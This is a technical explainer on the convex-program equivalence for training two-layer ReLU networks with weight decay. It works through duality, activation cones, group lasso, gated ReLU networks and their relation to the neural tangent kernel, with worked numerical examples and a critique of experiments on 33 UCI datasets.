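The dual problem is to maximise this bound over all permitted r. It is convex and has only n variables, but it has infinitely many constraints, one for every possible neuron. When the bound is tight, the best r is the list of errors that the optimal network leaves. The constraints then mean that no neuron, whether or not the network uses it, has a correlation above β with those errors. The algorithm of Bengio and colleagues stops when this same condition is met.

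Rescaling the neurons has to come before applying duality because, as Ergen and Pilanci point out, applying duality directly to the weight-decay objective does not give a tight bound.

### Finitely many activation patterns

Although there are infinitely many possible neurons, a neuron can only be on for some subset of the n training examples. Pilanci and Ergen number the subsets that can occur from 1 to P and write each one as a diagonal matrix Dᵢ, with a 1 for every example that is on and a 0 for every example that is off. The neurons with pattern Dᵢ are those that satisfy

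(2Dᵢ − I)Xu ≥ 0.

The matrix 2Dᵢ − I has +1 for the examples that are on and −1 for the others, so the inequality means that x·u is at least zero for the first group and at most zero for the rest. These vectors u form a cone, because adding two of them, or multiplying one by a positive number, gives another. Zeger and Pilanci call the cones activation chambers.

Ergen and Pilanci illustrate the patterns with three training inputs, (2, 2), (3, 3) and (1, 0). Three inputs have eight subsets, but only four can occur if the neurons have no constant offset, because (2, 2) and (3, 3) lie in the same direction from the origin and every neuron is either on at both or off at both. With u = (p, q), the four patterns are as follows.

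| Examples that are on | Condition on u | Diagonal of Dᵢ | Range of directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | p ≥ 0 and p + q ≥ 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 135° |
| (2, 2) and (3, 3) | p ≤ 0 and p + q ≥ 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 45° |
| (1, 0) | p ≥ 0 and p + q ≤ 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 45° |
| None | p ≤ 0 and p + q ≤ 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 135° |

A neuron that is off at all three points contributes nothing, which leaves three non-empty patterns. Adding an offset makes all eight subsets possible, because the three points do not lie on one line. For instance, a neuron with input weights (1, 1) and an offset of −5 is on at (3, 3) and off at (2, 2).

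Inside a cone, the ReLU output max(Xu, 0) equals DᵢXu, which is linear in u. The constraints of the dual problem therefore split into P groups, one for each pattern. In each group, r·DᵢXu must stay between −β and β for every u in the pattern's cone with length at most 1. Finding the worst u in a cone means maximising a linear function over a convex set, which is a convex problem. The search for a neuron, which blocked the earlier methods, becomes P convex problems, though P grows quickly with the dimension of the data.

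### Taking the dual again

To get back to a minimisation, attach a price λ ≥ 0 to each constraint and add the price times the unused room to the dual objective. For a neuron u of length 1 in cone i, this adds λ(β − r·DᵢXu). With v = λu, the added term is

β‖v‖ − r·DᵢXv,

and v lies in the same cone as u. If several neurons in one cone have a price, the sum of their vectors is also in the cone, and its length is at most the sum of their lengths. One vector vᵢ per cone is therefore enough. The constraints with the opposite sign give a vector wᵢ in the same way, with the term β‖wᵢ‖ + r·DᵢXwᵢ. Together with the dual objective, this makes

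r·(y − Σᵢ DᵢX(vᵢ − wᵢ)) − ½‖r‖² + β Σᵢ (‖vᵢ‖ + ‖wᵢ‖).

The best r is the vector in the first bracket. Putting it in gives the convex program of Pilanci and Ergen: minimise

½ ‖Σᵢ DᵢX(vᵢ − wᵢ) − y‖² + β Σᵢ (‖vᵢ‖ + ‖wᵢ‖)

subject to

(2Dᵢ − I)Xvᵢ ≥ 0 and (2Dᵢ − I)Xwᵢ ≥ 0 for i = 1, …, P.

This is a group lasso with linear constraints. The feature matrix consists of the blocks D₁X, …, D_P X, each a copy of the data with some rows set to zero. Every block appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the coefficients of each signed block form a group. Pilanci and Ergen's proof treats the cones more formally but reaches the same program. Standard theory guarantees that this program and the dual problem have equal values, because r = 0 strictly satisfies every constraint when β > 0.

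### Rebuilding the network closes the gap

So far the convex program gives only a lower bound on the training objective. To prove equality, Pilanci and Ergen turn its solution into a network. Each non-zero vᵢ becomes a neuron with

u = vᵢ/√‖vᵢ‖, a = √‖vᵢ‖,

and each non-zero wᵢ becomes a neuron with

u = wᵢ/√‖wᵢ‖, a = −√‖wᵢ‖.

The constraint on vᵢ ensures that this neuron is on for exactly the examples that Dᵢ marks, except any where its weighted sum is zero. Its contribution to the outputs is therefore max(Xu, 0)a = DᵢXvᵢ, the same as in the convex program. Half the sum of its squared weights is ½(‖vᵢ‖ + ‖vᵢ‖) = ‖vᵢ‖, so the penalties match too. The network's objective therefore equals the value of the convex program, which no network can go below, so the network is a global minimum of the original objective.

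Zeger and Pilanci mention another proof that merges neurons instead of using duality. It first balances the neurons of an arbitrary network. When two neurons have the same pattern and output weights of the same sign, it merges them by adding their vectors uⱼ|aⱼ|. The sum lies in the same cone, so the outputs on the training set stay the same, and by the triangle inequality the penalty does not rise. Repeating this leaves at most one vᵢ and one wᵢ per pattern. Every network therefore gives a permitted point of the convex program with an equal or lower objective, and the rebuilding formula proves the other direction.

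Merging also shows why the equivalence concerns the training data. Suppose all training inputs have positive coordinates, and two neurons with output weights of 1 have input weights (1, 0) and (0, 1). Both neurons are active on every training example. Merging them into one neuron with the vector (1, 1) lowers the penalty from 2β to about 1.41β without changing any training output. But at the new input (1, −1), the original pair outputs 1 and the merged neuron outputs 0.

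The dual problem remains useful because any permitted r gives a lower bound on the objective. This bound certifies how far, at most, a trained network's objective value is from the optimum, even when the optimum is unknown. Gradient descent on the original objective does not provide such a bound.

### The three points worked through

Give the points (2, 2), (3, 3) and (1, 0) the labels 2, 3 and −1, and set β = 0.1. Of the six groups in the convex program, the solution uses two. One has a plus sign and serves (2, 2) and (3, 3), with v = (0, 0.992). The other has a minus sign and serves (1, 0), with w = (0.859, −0.859). The other four groups are exactly zero. The rebuilt network computes

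f(x) = 0.992 max(x₂, 0) − 0.859 max(x₁ − x₂, 0),

where x₁ and x₂ are the two coordinates of the input. Its outputs on the training points are 1.98, 2.98 and −0.86.

To check that this is optimal, let r be the network's errors, about 0.015, 0.023 and −0.141. Each of the two neurons, scaled to length 1, has a correlation with r of exactly 0.1 in absolute value, and no other neuron of length 1 exceeds that. The lower bound r·y − ½‖r‖² is then 0.231, which equals the network's objective, so no network of any width can do better on these data.

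The penalty shrinks the coefficient of the neuron that fits (1, 0) by 14% and that of the neuron that fits (2, 2) and (3, 3) by less than 1%. The second neuron fits two examples with larger inputs, so shrinking it would add much more error for the same reduction in penalty. If β rises to 0.71, the group for (1, 0) becomes exactly zero and a single neuron remains.

Both neurons lie on the edge of their cones, so the constraints affect the solution. A neuron along (1, 1) could fit just (2, 2) and (3, 3) with a smaller norm than one along (0, 1), but a ReLU neuron along (1, 1) is also on at (1, 0). Without the constraints, the program could fit all three labels exactly with a group norm of 1.71, whereas a ReLU network needs 2.41. Dropping the constraints gives the training problem of a gated ReLU network, in which a separate vector determines when each neuron is on.

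### How many neurons are enough

The rebuilding formula makes one neuron for each non-zero group, so the original network needs at least that many neurons to represent the solution. This number is the critical width m*, which depends on the data, the labels and β. In the three-point example, m* is 2 at β = 0.1 and 1 at β = 0.75. The extra neurons in a wider network can be zero, so the equivalence holds for every width m ≥ m*.

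The convex program may have far more groups than there are training examples, but some optimal solution uses at most n of them, where n is the number of examples. Suppose an optimal network has more than n neurons. Each neuron's outputs on the training set form a list of n numbers, and more than n such lists must be linearly dependent. We can therefore rescale the neurons' contributions without changing the network's outputs on the training set. The penalty varies linearly as we do this, and it can't fall in either direction because the network is already optimal, so it must stay constant. We can continue until one neuron's contribution reaches zero, remove that neuron, and repeat until at most n remain.

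This is Carathéodory's theorem applied to neural networks, and Bach gives a bound of n. Pilanci and Ergen cite a more general version from Rosset and colleagues with a bound of n + 1, although they also state m* ≤ n elsewhere. With 1,000 training examples, a width of 1,001 is enough under either bound, whatever the input dimension.

Solutions with different numbers of neurons can be equally good. Place three inputs on the unit circle at 120° to one another, starting at (1, 0), and give each the label 1. One optimal network has three neurons, each pointing at one of the inputs. Another computes

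f(x) = (1 − β)(max(x₁, 0) + 2 max(−x₁, 0))

with only two. For any β below 1, both networks output 1 − β at all three inputs and have the same penalty. At the new input (0, 1), the three-neuron network outputs about 0.87(1 − β) and the two-neuron network outputs 0.

When there is more than one optimal solution, Pilanci and Ergen allow m* to be taken from the one with the fewest non-zero groups, which gives 2 here. A solver may return a solution with more non-zero groups. Zeger and Pilanci describe an algorithm that prunes such solutions by removing neurons whose outputs are combinations of the others'. On these data it would keep all three neurons because their outputs on the training set are independent, so pruning does not always reach the smallest optimal network.

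### A few linear models, each for part of the data

The convex program describes an optimally trained network as a sum of linear models, one for each group (vᵢ or wᵢ). Each model applies only to the examples in its pattern, and the group norm leaves most patterns with no model. Ergen and Pilanci therefore describe two-layer networks as sparse mixtures of locally linear models.

In the three-point example, the network uses the model 0.992x₂ for (2, 2) and (3, 3), and the model −0.859(x₁ − x₂) for (1, 0). These two linear models and their conditions (x₂ > 0 for the first and x₁ > x₂ for the second) determine the network's output for any input. One cannot tell from the original objective that so few linear models will be enough, since it contains only a sum of squares, which on its own tends to spread weight out.

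The patterns only list training examples, so they do not directly specify which models apply to a new input. In the rebuilt network, the linear model vᵢ is on wherever x·vᵢ is positive. The vector vᵢ therefore sets both the neuron's slope and the boundary of its region, so moving the region means changing the model. A general piecewise-linear function does not require this link between slope and boundary.

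Pilanci and Ergen contrast this picture with the kernel regime, in which individual neurons barely move from their random start. The convex program has no random start. The labels determine which patterns remain in the solution, and a pattern that helps the fit can enter even if a random neuron is unlikely to have it. They think this is why the convex theory explains more about the features that networks learn.

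### What "exact" covers

The theorem is "exact" in that, for every dataset, every β > 0 and every width m ≥ m*, the minimum of the regularised training objective equals the value of the convex program. The rebuilding formula gives networks that reach this minimum. Unlike the kernel limit, the result doesn't require random weights, large width or any assumption about the inputs. Pilanci and Ergen extend it to any convex loss, and Ergen and Pilanci extend it to offsets and to other piecewise-linear activations such as leaky ReLU and the absolute value.

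All optimal networks also give the same outputs on the training set. The squared error is strictly convex in the outputs, so if two optimal solutions had different outputs, their average would have a lower objective. The networks can still differ at other inputs, as they do in the example with three inputs on the circle. The equivalence does not establish how well an optimal network predicts new data, which is a separate statistical question.

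The theorem does not describe the path of gradient descent, which may still end at a poor local minimum or another stationary point of the original objective.

The theorem also does not cover networks narrower than m*. For example, if the inputs are 1 and −1, both with label 1, and the neurons have no offset, each neuron can be on at only one input, so the optimum needs two neurons. At β = 0.1, the convex program and the best two-neuron network both have an objective of 0.19. The best one-neuron network outputs 0 on one of the examples, and its objective is 0.595. For narrow networks, the convex program still gives a valid lower bound, but the bound can be far below the true optimum.

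### When weight decay becomes very small

As β shrinks, the optimal network fits the training labels more and more closely. In the three-point example the squared-error term is about 1.04β², while the penalty is about 2.41β. For small β, nearly all of the objective is therefore penalty. If some network can fit the labels exactly, dividing the objective by β and letting β go to zero leaves the problem of minimising

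Σᵢ (‖vᵢ‖ + ‖wᵢ‖)

subject to

Σᵢ DᵢX(vᵢ − wᵢ) = y

and the same cone constraints. The solution is the interpolant of least group norm. For the three points it is

f(x) = max(x₂, 0) − max(x₁ − x₂, 0),

which fits the labels 2, 3 and −1 exactly and has a group norm of 1 + √2, or about 2.41.

Pilanci and Ergen give the least group norm a geometric meaning. Each neuron with input weights of length at most 1 produces a vector of outputs on the training set. The least group norm is the factor by which the smallest convex set containing all these vectors and their negatives must be scaled to reach the label vector y. They call this factor the neural gauge. It is small for labels that a single neuron with short weights can produce, and large for labels that require many neurons or long weights.

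Some sets of labels cannot be interpolated. For example, a ReLU network without an offset always outputs 1.5 times as much at (3, 3) as at (2, 2), so it cannot fit the label 1 at both points, whatever its width. In such cases, the solution in the limit has the smallest group norm among those that minimize the squared error.

When β is exactly zero, all interpolating networks have the same objective value, but letting β approach zero selects the one with the smallest group norm. In kernel ridge regression, letting the penalty approach zero likewise selects a single interpolant. Ergen and Pilanci note that both limits minimise a norm over features fixed before training, with an l2 norm in the kernel limit and a group norm in the convex program.

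## How the two are related: a kernel fixed in advance and a kernel learned from the labels

Dwaraknath and colleagues studied the gated ReLU network, a close variant of the ReLU network. They showed that its NTK and its convex program use the same features on the training data but weight the activation patterns differently. The NTK's weights depend only on the inputs, while the convex program, a group lasso, also fits them to the labels.

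### A neuron with a separate gate

A ReLU neuron uses one vector uⱼ for two jobs: its direction determines where the neuron is on, and x·uⱼ is the output there. A gated ReLU neuron has a second vector gⱼ, the gate, for the first job. The network is

f(x) = Σⱼ 1{x·gⱼ ≥ 0} (x·uⱼ) aⱼ.

Mishkin, Sahiner and Pilanci (2022), in *Fast Convex Optimization for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, credit this activation to a 2019 paper by Fiat and others. Setting gⱼ = uⱼ gives the ordinary ReLU. With a different gate, a single neuron can output positive values for some inputs and negative values for others, which a ReLU neuron cannot do.

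The convex program for this network is easier to derive than the one for ReLU. Take one gate for each activation pattern Dᵢ. On the training data, the neuron with that gate outputs DᵢXuᵢaᵢ, so only the product zᵢ = uᵢaᵢ matters. Of all the ways to split zᵢ into a vector and a number, the cheapest has ½(‖uᵢ‖² + aᵢ²) = ‖zᵢ‖, by the same rescaling argument as for ReLU. Training with weight decay therefore amounts to minimising

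½ ‖Σᵢ DᵢXzᵢ − y‖² + β Σᵢ ‖zᵢ‖.

This is a plain group lasso. It has no cone constraints, because the gate sets the pattern whatever zᵢ is, and it needs no separate positive and negative groups, because zᵢ can point in any direction. A second neuron with the same pattern would not help, because one can merge the two as in the ReLU case. The optimum is therefore the same whether training also adjusts the gates, as in the paper, or leaves them fixed, as in the slides by Dwaraknath and colleagues, provided every pattern has a gate.

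Dropping the cone constraints can only lower the optimum, so the gated program gives a lower bound for the ReLU network. To convert a gated solution into a ReLU network, Mishkin and colleagues write each zᵢ as the difference of two vectors in the pattern's cone, a step they call cone decomposition. Each vector becomes a ReLU neuron, and the training outputs stay the same, but the norm usually grows. If the training inputs are linearly independent, which requires n ≤ d, the norm at most doubles. With many more examples than dimensions, the cones become narrow and no universal factor limits the growth, so the bound depends on the data. *Polynomial Learning of Positive ReLU Networks under Gaussian Inputs* (2026) uses a similar conversion and cites Dwaraknath and colleagues as a precedent.

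### One kernel for each activation pattern

Each gate defines a simple feature map, which passes x through unchanged if x·gᵢ ≥ 0 and otherwise returns zero. On the training data the feature matrix is DᵢX, and its kernel matrix is

Kᵢ = DᵢXXᵀDᵢ.

Dwaraknath and colleagues call this a masking kernel. It is the matrix of inner products between the inputs, with a zero wherever at least one of the two examples is off.

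Masking kernels can be mixed with weights ηᵢ ≥ 0 that add up to 1, giving K(η) = Σᵢ ηᵢKᵢ. Ridge regression with the mixed kernel minimises

½ ‖Σᵢ DᵢXzᵢ − y‖² + (λ/2) Σᵢ ‖zᵢ‖²/ηᵢ.

The model is the same as in the group lasso, but the penalty is a weighted sum of squares. A pattern with a small ηᵢ is penalized heavily, and one with ηᵢ = 0 cannot be used. When the ηᵢ are fixed, this is an ordinary kernel method.

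In multiple kernel learning the labels determine the weights too. Bach, Lanckriet and Jordan, in *Multiple Kernel Learning, Conic Duality, and the SMO Algorithm*, trace the idea to work by Lanckriet and others in 2004, which showed that finding the best mix of kernels for a support vector machine (a kernel classifier) is a convex problem. As *SpicyMKL* (2009) explains, raising a kernel's weight always lowers the objective, because it reduces the penalty on using that kernel's features, so without a limit on the weights the model can badly overfit. One way to limit them is to require that they add up to 1.

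### The group norm as a choice of kernel

The group lasso does not mention kernel weights, but they are hidden in its penalty. For any vectors zᵢ,

(Σᵢ ‖zᵢ‖)² = min over η of Σᵢ ‖zᵢ‖²/ηᵢ,

where the weights η are non-negative and add up to 1. To prove this, write ‖zᵢ‖ as (‖zᵢ‖/√ηᵢ)·√ηᵢ and apply the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality:

(Σᵢ ‖zᵢ‖)² ≤ (Σᵢ ‖zᵢ‖²/ηᵢ)(Σᵢ ηᵢ) = Σᵢ ‖zᵢ‖²/ηᵢ.

The two sides are equal when each ηᵢ is that vector's share of the total length, ‖zᵢ‖/Σₖ‖zₖ‖. For two vectors of length 3 and 1, the left side is (3 + 1)² = 16. Equal weights give 9/0.5 + 1/0.5 = 20, while weights of ¾ and ¼ give 12 + 4 = 16.

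If one minimises the ridge objective over both z and η, the identity turns its penalty into (λ/2)(Σᵢ‖zᵢ‖)², which is λ/2 times the square of the group norm. The gated program's penalty is β times the group norm itself. But near a solution with group norm S, the squared penalty rises at the rate λS as the group norm increases, so that solution also solves the gated program with β = λS. *Consistency of the group Lasso and multiple kernel learning* (2007) notes that the two penalties give the same path of solutions as their strengths vary.

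Training a gated ReLU network with weight decay is therefore multiple kernel learning with the masking kernels. *High-Dimensional Non-Linear Variable Selection through Hierarchical Kernel Learning* (2009) drew the same conclusion for the group lasso in general, and Dwaraknath and colleagues applied it to the network. The learned weight of a pattern is its share of the group norm, so a pattern without a neuron has zero weight.

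For any fixed η, the lowest value of the ridge objective is

(λ/2) yᵀ(K(η) + λI)⁻¹y.

Multiple kernel learning finds the η that minimizes this number. As λ shrinks to zero, the fit becomes exact, and minimizing the number amounts to minimizing yᵀK(η)⁻¹y, the squared norm of the kernel interpolant.

### The neural tangent kernel is one of the mixes

To get the gated network's NTK, draw the gates and the weights independently from the standard normal distribution and multiply the output by 1/√(2m). The gradient with respect to uⱼ is aⱼx/√(2m) where the gate is on, and the gradient with respect to aⱼ is x·uⱼ/√(2m). The gates have no useful gradient, since a small change in a gate does not usually switch any example. At infinite width, the kernel is

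H(x, x′) = ½ E[1{gate on at x and x′} (a² x·x′ + (x·u)(x′·u))].

The average of a² is 1, and the average of (x·u)(x′·u) is x·x′. Both are independent of the gate, so

H(x, x′) = x·x′ × P(gate on at x and x′) = x·x′ (π − θ)/(2π).

This is the part of the ReLU kernel that comes from training the input weights. The other part, which has the factor |x||x′|, is missing. That part arises because a ReLU neuron uses the same weights u for its gate and its output, so x·u is positive wherever the neuron is on.

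Now evaluate H on the training inputs. A random gate g produces some pattern D(g), and

H = E[D(g)XXᵀD(g)].

Only finitely many patterns are possible. Grouping the gates by the pattern they produce gives

H = Σᵢ η̃ᵢKᵢ, where η̃ᵢ is the probability that a random gate produces pattern Dᵢ.

These probabilities depend on X but not on y. They add up to 1, so the NTK is one of the kernels that multiple kernel learning can choose. Ridge regression with the NTK is the gated model with the penalty Σᵢ‖zᵢ‖²/η̃ᵢ, and the group lasso is the same model with weights chosen to minimize the objective for the given labels. The NTK's objective at a given λ therefore cannot be lower than the learned kernel's.

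Geometrically, η̃ᵢ is the fraction of all directions that lie in the cone of pattern i. For the three points (2, 2), (3, 3) and (1, 0) from the convex derivation, η̃ᵢ is 3/8 for the pattern with all three on and for the empty pattern, and 1/8 for each of the other two. For the labels 2, 3 and −1, the gated program fits the data using only the two patterns with fraction 1/8, with a squared group norm of 2.91. The NTK has three quarters of its weight on the other two patterns, and its squared norm is 6.26.

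Dwaraknath and colleagues also obtain H from a ReLU network with fixed output weights, half positive and half negative. Lecture notes from the University of British Columbia (2023) begin with a similar network because fixed output weights make the kernel simpler. Such a network can still represent every function that an ordinary ReLU network can, but its weight decay does not act as a group norm, because splitting a neuron into k equal copies, each with 1/k of its input weights, leaves the function unchanged and divides the penalty by k. Only the gated network gives both the group lasso and the NTK.

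### Two inputs 60° apart

The smallest interesting case has two unit vectors as inputs, at an angle of 60°, so their inner product is ½. A random gate is on for both inputs with probability 1/3, for neither with probability 1/3, for only the first with probability 1/6, and for only the second with probability 1/6.

The masking kernel for "both on" has rows (1, 1/2) and (1/2, 1). The other two non-empty patterns each have a single 1 on the diagonal, and the empty pattern's kernel is zero. Mixing them gives a diagonal of 1/3 + 1/6 = 1/2 and an off-diagonal entry of 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. The formula for H gives the same matrix.

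The squared norm of the smallest interpolant depends on the labels as follows.

| Labels | NTK | NTK without the empty pattern | Gated program | ReLU program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 3 | 2 | 4/3 | 4/3 |
| (1, −1) | 6 | 4 | 4 | 16/3 |

For the labels (1, 1), the gated program puts all its weight on the pattern "both on". One neuron of length 2/√3 (about 1.155), pointing midway between the inputs, fits both labels. This neuron is also a valid ReLU neuron, so the ReLU program has the same optimum. The NTK cannot concentrate its weight on one pattern, and its interpolant has a vector of length 0.866 for "both on" and one of length 0.25 for each single pattern.

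Part of the NTK's disadvantage is only a matter of scale. The empty pattern takes a third of the weight and contributes nothing. Removing it and rescaling the other weights to add up to 1 multiplies the kernel by 1.5, which lowers the squared norm from 3 to 2 for the labels (1, 1) and from 6 to 4 for (1, −1). If λ is also multiplied by 1.5, the predictions don't change, so tuning λ removes this part of the gap. For (1, −1) that is the whole gap, since 4 is the gated optimum. For (1, 1) the gated optimum is 4/3, and the remaining gap comes from how the weight is shared among the other patterns.

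The second row also shows that the cone constraints raise the group norm from 2 to 2.309, and its square from 4 to 16/3. A gated network can fit the label 1 at the first input with a vector of length 1 along that input, using a gate that is off at the second. A ReLU neuron along the first input would also be on at the second, because the angle between the two inputs is less than 90°. To be off there, the neuron must point 30° away from the first input, and it then needs a length of 1/cos 30°, or about 1.155, to fit the label. The same happens at the second input.

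The result that the NTK can't beat the learned kernel does not carry over to the NTK of an ordinary ReLU network in which both layers train, which has an extra term. For the same two inputs, this kernel has 1 on the diagonal and 0.471 off it, and the squared norms are 1.36 and 3.78. The second is below 4, the lowest value that any mix of masking kernels can reach.

### Going from the fixed weights to the learned ones

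Because the NTK's weights are one point in the set that multiple kernel learning searches, an algorithm can start there and improve them. Dwaraknath and colleagues use iteratively reweighted least squares, an established method for the lasso and group lasso. It relies on a second identity, without the requirement that the weights add up to 1:

Σᵢ ‖zᵢ‖ = min over η > 0 of ½ Σᵢ (‖zᵢ‖²/ηᵢ + ηᵢ).

The minimum is at ηᵢ = ‖zᵢ‖. The algorithm alternates between the two sets of variables:

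1. Set each ηᵢ to the NTK weight η̃ᵢ.
2. Solve the weighted ridge problem for the vectors zᵢ, with λ = β.
3. Set each ηᵢ to ‖zᵢ‖ plus a small constant, and go back to step 2.

The first pass through step 2 is ordinary ridge regression with the NTK. Later passes penalize patterns with long vectors less and patterns with short vectors more. The small constant prevents division by zero when a pattern drops out. Apart from the effect of this constant, no step can raise the joint objective, which is convex in z and η together.

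The paper's pseudocode takes the square root of ‖zᵢ‖ plus the constant, but its text gives ηᵢ = ‖zᵢ‖. The square root is probably a misprint. Taken literally, it would produce a penalty on ‖zᵢ‖ to the power 3/2, which does not set groups exactly to zero.

Here are the first few rounds for the labels (1, 1) in the 60° example, in the limit of exact fit. The weights exclude the empty pattern and are rescaled to add up to 1.

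| Round | Weight of "both on" | Weight of each single pattern | Group norm of the solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (NTK) | 0.500 | 0.250 | 1.366 |
| 2 | 0.634 | 0.183 | 1.291 |
| 3 | 0.750 | 0.125 | 1.239 |
| 4 | 0.839 | 0.081 | 1.206 |
| 11 | 0.996 | 0.002 | 1.156 |

Each round divides the ratio of the single patterns to "both on" by √3, and the group norm approaches its optimum of 1.155. The empty pattern disappears after round 1 because its vector has no effect on the fit and shrinks to zero.

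For the labels (1, −1), the weights of the non-empty patterns stay in the same proportion to one another. The NTK interpolant has vectors of length 1, ½ and ½, which add up to the optimal group norm of 2, so it is already one of the many solutions of the group lasso. Another solution uses only the two single patterns, with a vector of length 1 for each. When the group lasso has several optimal solutions, the starting weights can determine which one the algorithm reaches, and in this case they lead to one that is not sparse.

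### Predictions away from the training data

A smaller norm on the training set does not by itself mean better predictions. We can see this with the labels (1, 1) again, by comparing the two interpolants at new inputs of length 1.

| New input | NTK | Single neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Midway between the training inputs | 1.083 | 1.155 |
| Opposite to the midpoint | −0.217 | 0 |

On the far side, the neuron outputs 0, whereas the kernel function becomes negative. The labels do not determine which is right. The correct value at the opposite input is 0 if a single ReLU neuron generated the labels, and −1.155 if a linear function with the same slope did. In the linear case, the kernel prediction is closer. Dwaraknath and colleagues bound the error at the training inputs but derive no result for new ones. They call the NTK "suboptimal" with respect to the training objective.

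The equality between the NTK and the mix of masking kernels also holds only on the training data. At a new input, some gates of a single pattern are on and others are off. The NTK averages over all of them, while a gated network with one gate per pattern uses only one. Suppose the labels are (1, −1) and the network uses the two single patterns. At the midpoint, its prediction is 0.87 if the gate for the first input is on and the other is off, and 0 if both are off. Both choices of gates give the same training outputs and the same penalty.

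In a ReLU network, each neuron's weights determine its gate, so the gate cannot be chosen separately. Cone decomposition converts a gated solution to a ReLU network with the same predictions, but it may increase the norm of the weights.

### Tests on small problems and on 33 datasets

Dwaraknath and colleagues first ran the reweighting algorithm on five training points on a line, with a 1 appended to each input. Each pattern then switches on all the points to one side of some threshold, which makes ten patterns, and the NTK weights can be computed exactly. The NTK solution had a higher group-lasso objective than the optimum found by a standard convex solver. Reweighting reached that optimum from both the NTK weights and random starting weights.

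They compared the resulting functions with a ReLU network of 100 neurons after 200,000 steps of gradient descent with weight decay. After cone decomposition, the group-lasso function matched the network's, while the NTK produced a smoother curve. The plot is evidence that the group lasso describes this trained network better than the NTK does. It does not show that the smoother curve is "erroneous", as they call it, because five points do not determine the correct values between them.

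In the second test, a random gated network with ten neurons served as a "teacher" and labelled ten random inputs in five dimensions. Ten inputs in general position have 512 patterns in five dimensions, so Dwaraknath and colleagues sampled patterns and estimated the NTK weights from random gates. As in the first test, the NTK start was above the optimum and reweighting converged to the optimum. The empty pattern cannot explain the gap here, since its average probability for random inputs like these is only about one in a thousand. Both tests confirm that the algorithm minimises its intended objective, but neither measures accuracy on new data.

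They compared the reweighted method with the NTK on 33 classification datasets from the UCI repository, a public collection, with at most 1,000 examples each. They trained on 75% of each dataset, tested on the rest, and tuned the penalty separately for each method over seven values from 0.00001 to 10. The reweighted method was more accurate than the NTK on 19 datasets, equally accurate on 7 and less accurate on 7. Some of its gains were large, such as 87.8% against 74.3% on heart-hungarian. But on Australian credit data, the NTK scored 100% and the reweighted method 74%.

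These scores come from a single split of each dataset, and many of the test sets are tiny. Five of the 19 wins and two of the seven losses were by one test example. On "trains", which has ten examples, both methods got two of the three test examples right.

A more serious problem is that many of the accuracies are lower than those from always guessing the largest class. The data preparation follows *Do we Need Hundreds of Classifiers to Solve Real World Classification Problems?* (Fernández-Delgado, Cernadas and colleagues, 2014), which lists the share of each dataset's largest class. Both methods score below that share on 11 of the 33 datasets, including eight of the 19 wins. On the congressional voting data, which has two classes, both score 26.6%, so reversing every prediction would raise the accuracy to 73.4%.

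Mishkin and colleagues trained the gated model on several of the same datasets and got much higher accuracies, so the model itself does not seem to be at fault. They used different splits and chose the settings by cross-validation. All figures are percentages.

| Dataset | Largest class | NTK | Reweighted | Gated program (Mishkin and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| blood | 76.2 | 52.4 | 58.3 | 79.9 |
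| pima | 65.1 | 55.2 | 59.9 | 74.5 |
| planning | 71.4 | 43.5 | 54.3 | 69.4 |
| Indian liver | 71.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 | 72.4 |
| German credit | 70.0 | 51.2 | 57.6 | 74.0 |

Without the 11 doubtful datasets, the reweighted method has 11 wins, 5 ties and 6 losses. If the two methods were equally good, it would win at least 11 of the 17 untied comparisons about one time in six. The experiment is only weak evidence for a modest advantage from learned weights.

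### Other ways to fit a kernel to the labels

The list of masking kernels is fixed and finite, which is unusual and makes finding the best mix a convex problem. Other researchers have adapted kernels to the labels without such a list. Of their work, *Weighted Neural Tangent Kernel* is closest to the masking-kernel approach. It weights parts of the NTK differently, which corresponds to training the network's parameters at different speeds, and fits the weights by multiple kernel learning. In its experiments, the weighted kernels outperformed the ordinary NTKs.

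One can transform the inputs instead of mixing kernels. *A Variational Analysis of Kernel Learning with Learnable Linear Transformations* (2025) studies functions of the form f(Ux), where both the matrix U and the kernel function f are learned. It treats U as the counterpart of a two-layer network's input weights and f as that of the output layer. This model can learn which directions in the input matter, but its training problem is non-convex again.

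A third approach looks for a learned kernel inside an ordinary network during training. Takakura and Suzuki (2024), in *Mean-field Analysis on Two-layer Neural Networks from a Kernel Perspective*, let the output layer train much faster than the hidden layer, so that training the hidden layer becomes a search over the kernel its neurons define. They prove that this kernel aligns with the target function, and that such networks can learn functions from a union of several kernel spaces more efficiently than any fixed kernel can. Schwab, Kelly and colleagues (2025) note that the NTK of a trained deep network often predicts as well as the network or better. They infer that gradient descent implicitly learns a kernel, and propose training the NTK directly to reduce its error on new data, whereas the reweighting algorithm minimises a training objective.

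## Which function each selects on one-dimensional data

When the input is one-dimensional, we can plot the functions that weight decay and the kernel select for the same data as curves. Our example uses the five inputs −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 with the labels 1, −1, 1, 1, −1. Each neuron has a bias, so neuron j outputs max(wⱼx + bⱼ, 0). This output is zero on one side of the point −bⱼ/wⱼ, called the neuron's kink, and a straight line on the other.

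The biases are essential here because without them every kink lies at zero, and the network can represent only one half-line on each side. Eshima and Yamada (2026), in *Effects of width-dependent model hyperparameters and ℓ2-regularization on the loss landscape*, solve this case in closed form and show that the slope on each side is the least-squares slope, shrunk towards zero by weight decay. For the five points, the result at very small β is the line −x/5, which passes through none of them.

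### Weight decay as a penalty on bending

Suppose weight decay applies to the input and output weights but not to the biases. As in the convex derivation, we can rescale each neuron so that |wⱼ| = 1, and the penalty becomes β Σⱼ |aⱼ|. From left to right, the slope of the network's function changes by aⱼ at the kink of neuron j, so the penalty limits how much the function can bend in total.

Savarese, Evron and colleagues (2019), in *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?*, made this exact. Over networks of any width that represent f, or come arbitrarily close to it, the smallest value of half the sum of squared weights is

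max( ∫ |f″(x)| dx, |f′(−∞) + f′(+∞)| ).

The integral is the total change of slope, and a sharp bend adds the size of its jump in slope. The boundary term matters for functions that are steep but hardly bend. The line f(x) = x has no bends, but a ReLU network needs two neurons to represent it, as max(x, 0) − max(−x, 0). The absolute values of their output weights add up to 2, which matches the boundary term, 1 + 1 = 2.

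Joining the five dots with straight lines gives slopes of −2, 2, 0 and −2. The slope changes by 4, 2 and 2, a total of 8. If the outer lines continue straight past the end dots, the boundary term is 4 and has no effect.

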